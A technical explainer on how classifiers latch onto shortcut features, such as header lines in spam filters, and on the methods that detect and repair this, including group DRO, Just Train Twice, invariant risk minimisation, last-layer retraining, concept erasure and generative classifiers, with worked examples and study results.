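They trained a support vector machine with DREBIN's features on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, it became worse than random guessing within a year. These are its F-scores, averaged over the 48 months:

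| Basis for rejection | No rejection | Accepted predictions | Rejected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, from one calibration set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| p, by majority vote over ten sets | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Classifier's own probability, one set | 0.405 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Classifier's own probability, ten sets | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Comparing apps with earlier examples worked much better than relying on the classifier's own probabilities. The F-score of zero in the first row means that the classifier detected none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude from it that the classifier would have got every rejected app wrong, but this does not follow, because an F-score does not count harmless apps that a classifier correctly calls harmless. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, but the collection contains only about 14 malicious apps a day, so many of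 the rejected apps must have been harmless, and the classifier may have been right about them.

The 26 rejections a day are well within the estimated labelling capacity of 80, but the collection contains only about 140 apps a day. Rejecting the same share of a large company's traffic would produce far more work than its analysts could do.

The test of the original Transcend simulated change over time by training on one malware collection and testing on another, a flaw that spam researchers would recognise. Feature distributions in the training and test malware differed much more than in Barbero and colleagues' data, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 697 compared with an average of 190. This would have made unfamiliar apps easier to detect than they are in practice.

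Herzog and colleagues tested ten Android malware classifiers and four versions of Transcendent over 30 months ending in December 2024. Setting uncertain apps aside lowered the F-score on the remaining apps for most classifiers but raised it for all four versions of Transcendent. The comparison slightly favours Transcendent because its thresholds were set using labelled data, while the other systems used only unlabelled scores. One detector, CADE, relies on errors lying far from the centre of each class. In this data, the errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical, so an analyst who reviewed only the unusual apps would have missed them.

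### Confident errors

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be most confident where the shortcut fails. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined classifiers that abstain when uncertain, using five datasets with known misleading features. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five. On the hair-colour task, however, accuracy on the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more often, because its confident predictions for that group were more likely to be wrong than its uncertain ones. On sentence pairs, abstaining on half of the examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose more, from 77% to 95%.

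*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) repeats the warning for a different reason: uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Those groups may then receive fewer predictions as well as less accurate ones.

The invented filter shows both the value and the limits of abstention. Suppose it abstains when the log-odds are between −2.5 and 2.5, which happens when the header line is absent and the body points to ham. It then abstains on 8% of mail like its training mail and on 48% of mail at the company. This jump is a useful warning, and Barbero and colleagues likewise recommend treating a rising abstention rate as a sign that a model is deteriorating. The filter is right on 82% of the company mail it still classifies, up from 50% without abstention. But it sends 74% of the ham it still classifies to the spam folder, and a filter that used only the body clue would be right 85% of the time without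 abstaining.

These checks do not reveal a shortcut while it still predicts the label. On mail like the training mail, the header line is as common as it was in training, the filter abstains no more than expected and 99% of its verdicts are correct. Trial removal seems to justify keeping the line, because the filter is 13.5 points less accurate without it.

Such a feature can fail abruptly. In the early 2000s, some filters favoured messages with a copyrighted poem in the header, because its owner had promised to sue any spammer who used it. SpamAssassin's default rules subtracted eight points from a message's spam score if it contained the poem, and a message needed five points to count as spam. The poem was a good sign of legitimate mail until around January 2004, when spammers began to copy it. Anyone could have seen that spammers were able to copy the poem, but its past accuracy gave no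 way to predict when they would start.

### Steps for a suspected header shortcut

For a filter already in use, a sensible order is:

1. **Find out what writes the line.** Check whether it comes from the sender's software, a mailing list, the developer's own servers or an earlier filter. Earlier verdicts should go before any retraining. Meyer (2003), in *(non-)spam count would go negative!*, conceded that spammers might be able to interfere with SpamBayes's training by forging lines that the program itself adds, because he could not find the code that removed them.
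2. **Compare its frequency in ham and spam**, separately for each source and for recent mail. If labels are scarce, label a small random sample.
3. **Measure reliance on the live filter.** Add the line to recent messages that lack it and remove it from those that have it, then count the changed verdicts. Deletion alone can mislead.
4. **Look for companions.** Train a simple classifier to predict from the rest of the message whether the line is present, and read its strongest words. These may include footers, list names or dates that would replace the line after stripping.
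5. **Train a replacement.** Use ham and spam from one source if possible. Otherwise strip, normalise or balance the line together with its companions.
6. **Test both filters on mail from elsewhere**, especially ham without the line and spam with it. This is the only step that can justify removing a line that still works on current mail.
7. **Run the replacement alongside the live filter.** Label some of the disagreements and a few random messages. Until the switch, deliver messages on which the two disagree with a warning, so that the recipient does not lose legitimate mail.
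8. **Switch if the gain elsewhere is worth the loss on current mail.** A filter that serves only one server may reasonably keep the line, as long as someone retrains it whenever the server's software changes.

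## Training or repairing a model so that it ignores a feature

Stripping a header line from the training data does little good if a footer carries the same information. A developer can instead leave the data alone and change how the model learns from them, or change the model afterwards. The main methods differ in how much the developer has to know:

| Method | What the developer must know | What it changes |
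|---|---|---|
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Which training examples have the feature | The weight of each group in training |
| Just Train Twice | Which examples in a small validation set have it | The weight of examples that a first model gets wrong |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Which source each example came from | The quantity that training minimises |
| Last-layer retraining | Which examples in a small balanced set have it | The final layer of a trained network |
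| Concept erasure | Which examples in a sample have it | The network's internal activity |
| Sparse autoencoder edits | How to recognise it among the network's internal features | The network's internal activity |
| Generative classification | Nothing about the feature | The kind of model |

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so small groups hardly count. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

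minimise over θ the largest L_g(θ) among all groups g,

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient algorithm for this. It keeps a weight q_g for each group and alternates between two steps:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
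2. Take a gradient step on θ that reduces Σ q_g × L_g(θ).

Here is one round of the first step for the invented spam filter with a header line and a body clue. The group weights start equal, and η is 0.5:

| Group | Share of training mail | Average loss | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham with the line | 49% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Ham without it | 1% | 2.78 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
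| Spam with the line | 0.5% | 3.42 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Spam without it | 49.5% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

In ordinary training, each group's weight is its share of the mail. Ham and spam with the line then pull the line's weight in opposite directions with equal force, because the filter is nearly right on the many ham messages and badly wrong on the few spam messages. After the update in the table, the pull from the spam is more than 500 times stronger, so the second step moves the line's weight towards zero. Training settles when the header has no influence and all four groups have the same loss, 0.42. The filter is then right on 85% of every group, so its average accuracy on mail like the training mail has dropped from 98.5% to 85%, but its worst-group accuracy has risen from 0% to 85%. Training with the same groups would also remove the influence of the mailing list's footer, even if nobody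 had noticed it, because the footer and the header line appear in the same messages.

Large networks complicate this because they can memorise the training data, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves almost nothing to reweight. On the hair-colour task, where blond men are the small group, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. They then made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times its usual strength, which stopped the networks from memorising the data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training. Ending training early had a similar effect.

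Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight worked almost as well as group DRO on the two image tasks but failed on the sentence pairs of MNLI, where worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, so it can stop emphasising a rare group that turns out to be easy.

### Reweighting a first model's mistakes

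Labelling every training example by group takes a lot of work. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, JTT, that avoids most of it. JTT trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeat each of those examples many times. The idea is that the first model will have learned little besides the shortcut, so its mistakes will mostly be examples that contradict the shortcut.

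The invented filter fits this description. Of 10,000 training messages, it misclassifies the 100 ham messages without the line and the 50 spam messages with it. With about 70 copies of each misclassified message, the line becomes equally common in ham and spam, and the second filter relies on the body. With 1,000 copies, the line becomes such a strong sign of spam that it overrides the body again.

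On real data the selection is rougher. Waterbirds photographed on land made up 1.2% of the training images in the waterbird task and 19.1% of the first model's mistakes. These are the results on four tasks, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second:

| Task | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% / 97.3% | 86.7% / 93.3% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| Hair colour | 47.2% / 95.6% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
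| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 67.9% / 82.4% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% / 92.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

JTT closes about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. The last row is weak evidence for either method, because just balancing toxic and harmless comments did about as well as group DRO, according to Liu and colleagues.

JTT also needs some group labels to work well. Liu and colleagues chose the number of copies and the length of the first training run by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on the waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on hair colour. On the waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, though half that number gave a worst-group accuracy of only 76.0%. But labelling even 119 images by group requires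 knowing what the shortcut is.

Wrong labels are also a danger, because a good first model's correct predictions on mislabelled examples will be counted as errors. The first three messages labelled legitimate that Peters's filter classified as spam really were spam, and JTT would have trained the next filter on many copies of these mislabelled messages.

### Requiring one classifier to suit every source

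Developers often know where each message came from, even if they don't know which of its features are artefacts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of the same name (IRM) that uses this information by treating each source as a separate training environment. It trains the model to find a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. A feature whose relation to the label varies between environments cannot be part of that representation, because the best weight for it would vary too.

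Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so IRM in practice minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)² ].

Here f is the score the model gives an input, R_e(f) is the average loss in environment e, and w is a dummy number that multiplies all the scores. The slope measures how the loss in that environment would change with a slight scaling of every score up or down. It is zero if the model's confidence is exactly right in that environment. The setting λ determines how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

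Suppose a rule based on a header line is right for 98.5% of the mail at one server and 80% at another. The best single level of confidence for both is 89.25%, which is too low for the first server and too high for the second. The slopes at the two servers are −0.20 and +0.20, and their squares add up to 0.077. A rule based on the body clue, which is right 85% of the time at both servers, has slopes of zero. The header rule still has the lower average loss, 0.34 against 0.42, so ordinary training would select it. IRM selects the body rule once λ exceeds about 2.1.

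Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits like those in the study of gradient starvation, with a quarter of the labels wrong. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but this link was reversed in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% in the test. A network trained with IRM was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% in the test, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw the digits in grey.

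The theory behind IRM is much less encouraging than this experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the training environments carries over to others only for linear models, and only if the number of environments grows with the number of parameters in the representation. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues argued that invariance can fail with few environments.

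This could happen with two servers. Suppose a header line is right 90% of the time at the first and 80% at the second, and a footer is right 80% of the time at the first and 90% at the second. A filter that gives both the same weight performs identically at the two servers, so with the right level of confidence its penalty is zero. Yet both features are unstable, and both could fail at a third server. Training on a third server might expose them, but a filter that also used a third shortcut could again perform equally well at every server. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that two environments are often enough in practice, as they were for their digits. Their reply is more reassuring when only one shortcut is suspected than it is for mail, which carries dozens of traces of its source.

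Experiments also give reason to doubt IRM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), a large comparison by two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, found that well-tuned ordinary training often matched the special methods. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, reports similarly disappointing results on text. On sentence pairs, for instance, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres such as fiction and telephone speech, and more when researchers built the environments to differ in how often a known bias occurred. IRM can therefore be defended on the grounds that ready-made environments often fail to expose the shortcut. This is plausible, but it is a large concession, because someone who can build environments that do expose it must already suspect a particular shortcut.

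### Three kinds of text shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, asked whether it matters how a shortcut arises. They used a fixed language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on top. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Generated by the label.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. It matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other.
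- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word reflected this variable in 99% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing property, such as length, fitted the label in 70% or 90% of cases.

In the test data they reversed each shortcut completely. The tasks were to predict whether readers had found a book review helpful, the subject of a news article (out of four), and whether a film plot was a thriller or a romance. Accuracy on the test data was as follows, with ordinary training first and IRM second:

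| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM performed better in all nine comparisons, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. Its advantage tended to grow as the two environments diverged, and it disappeared when they were identical, because there was then no difference for IRM to detect.

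The result in the middle row is the least secure. In a separate search for the best λ, ordinary training beat every version of IRM on confounded data in all 12 combinations of task and label noise, although the paper's text describes IRM as consistently better in that search. The researchers also chose λ by measuring accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a developer would not have if the shift were unknown.

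They then tried a shortcut that occurs naturally. Bias in Bios is a collection of short biographies labelled by profession, in which gender is a clue because, for example, most of the nurses are women. For ten pairs of professions, they chose biographies so that gender fitted the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels to make the model more likely to rely on gender. Average accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, whose biographies contain fewer other clues. For the most similar pair, attorney and paralegal, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

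IRM did less well with names that already mean something to a language model. In a set of film reviews, mentions of Morgan Freeman went mostly with praise and mentions of Adam Sandler mostly with criticism. Grunenwald and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when they put the misleading name into a review:

| Training | Overall test accuracy | Fall on negative reviews | Fall on positive reviews |
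|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 points | 15.1 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 points | 11.4 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 points | −5.1 points |

Even with the stronger penalty, the classifier doesn't learn to ignore the names. It still does worse on negative reviews that mention Freeman, and it now does better on positive reviews that mention Sandler. These two effects partly cancel, so the average fall is only 4.9 points.

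When the label shapes the text, as a spammer's purpose shapes an email, the best classifier depends on how common each label is. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the classes balanced in every environment and acknowledge that IRM would otherwise require one classifier to be best in all of them when none is. The share of spam varies widely between servers, so a developer should at least equalise it across the training sources and correct for the real share afterwards. The study also trained only the last layer, and a fully trained network has more freedom to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

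### Refitting the last layer

The final layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. A network that relies on a shortcut may still have extracted the stable features but given them too little weight. If so, refitting only the last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label is enough to correct the problem. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes this approach.

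Balancing the header line in the invented mail leaves only 300 messages, which is far too few to train a large network from scratch but may be plenty for a few hundred weights in one layer. These should preferably be messages the network has not trained on. It may have memorised its training messages, which would make its features look more reliable on them than they are. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the earlier layers on one part of the data and the last layer on another. The method compared favourably with group DRO and JTT on image and text tasks.

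Refitting can't add a feature that the earlier layers never extracted. It also doesn't reduce the model's reliance on other features that tend to occur with the header line, unless the balanced data happen to balance those too.

### Erasing a concept

*Concept erasure* edits a network's internal activity so that a chosen property, such as the presence of a header line, no longer shows in it. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for doing this with the smallest possible change. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it replaces the activity x with

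x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ),

where μ is the average activity and Σ its covariance matrix. Reading from the right, the formula rescales the activity so that all directions vary equally and independently (the + marks an inverse that skips directions with no variation). The projection P then picks out the one direction that is correlated with the property, and the last factor undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. Afterwards, the average activity is the same with and without the property. The developer needs to know which examples have the property only when computing P, not when the classifier is in use.

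The guarantee is that no linear classifier can predict the property with a lower average loss than a constant guess. Later nonlinear layers may still recover the property, so the edit is safest just before the last layer. Even there, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a linear score can still rank examples with the property above those without it more often than chance, because the two groups can have the same average but different distributions.

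Erasure can also remove too much. Suppose that a network represents the header line and, separately, a score for the body that averages +1 in spam and −1 in ham. In the invented training mail, the line almost coincides with the label, so the body score is strongly correlated with the line. LEACE removes that correlation, which shrinks the averages to about +0.06 and −0.06 and erases almost everything that distinguished spam from ham. A later method, SPLINCE, meets the same guarantee but keeps the covariance between the activity and the task label. One could also compute P from balanced messages, in which the line and the label are unrelated, so that erasure removes only the line. However, anyone who has such messages could refit the last layer instead.

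### Switching off internal features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. People can often recognise what such a feature responds to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used these features in a repair method called SHIFT, which finds the ones that most influence a classifier and switches off those that a person judges irrelevant to the task. In a classifier of professions trained on Bias in Bios, some influential features responded to terms from medicine or academia, while others detected the word "he" or female names.

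SHIFT, like LIME, asks someone to recognise a bad feature on sight, so it needs no labels for gender. Tests of the method do often use them. *SAEBench* (2025) scores an autoencoder by

(accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias − accuracy before),

measured on data in which gender and profession are unrelated. A score of 1 means that switching off features worked as well as having unbiased training data. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that the edits improved biased classifiers built on two language models. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), however, the choice of features to switch off came from their measured effect on balanced data, with no human judgement involved. Such results indicate what the edits can achieve when someone already has the data to retrain the last layer, and are weaker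 evidence about what a person could achieve without them.

Switching off a feature raises the same problem as masking a header line, because the classifier may treat the absence as evidence. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests the edited features on both the old classifier and a newly trained one. Retraining avoids the problem, but other features can then take over. Something similar happened with Fomin's detector of prompt attacks, where removing 14 suspect features changed almost nothing.

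### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

Zhiheng Li and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that image classifiers often use several shortcuts at once, and that reducing reliance on one can increase reliance on another.

The invented filter behaves the same way if we add a third clue. Suppose the spam in the collection is newer than the ham, so that the date indicates the right class 95% of the time. The original filter gives the header line more weight than the date, so it remains 92% accurate if all new mail has a recent date but the header line still indicates the class. Group DRO with groups based on the header removes that line's influence. Because the date outweighs the body clue, the repaired filter classifies every message by its date. When all mail is recent, it labels everything spam and is 50% accurate.

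Defining groups by both features doubles the number of groups, and the new ones can be tiny. Only two or three of the 10,000 training messages would be spam with the header line and an old date. JTT does not require a list of shortcuts for its training data, but its settings still depend on the groups that someone thought to check. So even if a repair raises worst-group accuracy for one feature, the classifier still has to be tested on mail from another source.

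### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers learn the probability of a label given the input. A *generative classifier* learns the reverse, p(x | y), which is how probable the input x would be if the label were y. It then picks the label with the largest p(x | y) × p(y). In a December 2025 paper, Li and colleagues built such classifiers from modern generative models. For text, they trained a small language model with a special marker for the label at the start of each document. To classify a new document, they ran the model once with each marker and chose the label whose marker made the text most probable. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, and chose the label with which the model removed the noise most accurately.

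The researchers trained all models from scratch and chose settings without any information about the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for the tissue slides, where it gives accuracy at a hospital that contributed no training data. "Last layer" here means retraining with balanced classes only, because the researchers withheld the group labels:

| Task | Ordinary training | JTT | Last layer | Generative |
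|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour | 50.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 65.8% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on all five tasks. JTT did much worse than in the paper that introduced it, partly because it lacked the labelled validation set and partly because the networks in that paper had already been trained on other images. For the same reasons, the 69.4% on hair colour does not contradict group DRO's 88.9%. Developers who have group labels should use them.

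Li and colleagues also investigated why the generative classifier did better. In the ordinary classifier of comments, the training signal from examples that fit the shortcut soon faded, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts. In the generative classifier it did not fade, because a model can always make a text slightly more probable. Training an ordinary classifier to predict the text as well, but without reference to the label, left worst-group accuracy at about 35%. The same network trained generatively reached 61.4%. The benefit therefore comes from modelling the text separately for each label.

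On that task, the generative classifier had much lower average accuracy than ordinary training, 79.8% compared with 90.6%. On three of the other tasks, it also had higher average accuracy. Li and colleagues describe the computation needed to run generative classifiers as currently impractical, especially for diffusion models, which process each image hundreds of times. Text takes less computation, since a spam filter would need only two passes per message.

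Generative classifiers fail when the stable feature is noisy. Li and colleagues compared two simple linear methods, one generative and one ordinary, on artificial data with a stable feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and about a thousand features of pure noise. When the stable feature was almost free of noise, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples, while the ordinary one needed thousands. They then made the stable feature four times as variable, though it alone would still have been right about 95% of the time. The generative method now did worse than the ordinary one, both on familiar data and on examples that contradicted the shortcut. Generative classifiers favour the features that are most consistent within a class. In the invented mail, the most consistent feature is the header line, which is why naive Bayes relies on it.

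### Choosing a method

None of these methods can make up for a missing group. If all the ham comes from one archive and all the spam from another, no message contradicts the shortcut. Two of the groups in Group DRO are then empty, JTT's first model makes no informative mistakes, and each of IRM's environments contains only one label. The early spam collections often came close to this, and their users could only find different mail or use cruder features.

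Stripping a known header line is enough if nothing else in the message marks the same source, because group DRO would also end up giving the line no weight. If other features also mark that source, group DRO is better, because it also removes the influence of those that mark the same messages as the line. For a large network already in use, refitting the last layer on a few hundred balanced messages is the easiest fix to try first. Concept erasure and autoencoder edits make more sense when several classifiers share one network, or when nobody can retrain it.

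Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is worth trying for a **suspected source effect**, where the developer knows the source of each message but not which features reveal it, if every source contains both ham and spam and the sources differ in more than their share of spam. IRM should be compared with ordinary training on the pooled mail. Both should be tuned on sources left out of training, because a penalty weight (λ) that suits one shortcut can be useless or harmful for another.

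The options are fewest when the **artefact is unknown**. JTT needs somebody to name the groups before its settings can be chosen properly, and it helps little if they are chosen by average accuracy instead. A generative classifier has the best results without this information, but only if the content of the message predicts the label more consistently than the artefact does, which nobody can check without knowing the artefact. Labelling a hundred or so messages from a new source would be more useful than any of these methods, because testing on them can reveal a problem and then help in choosing between the repairs.
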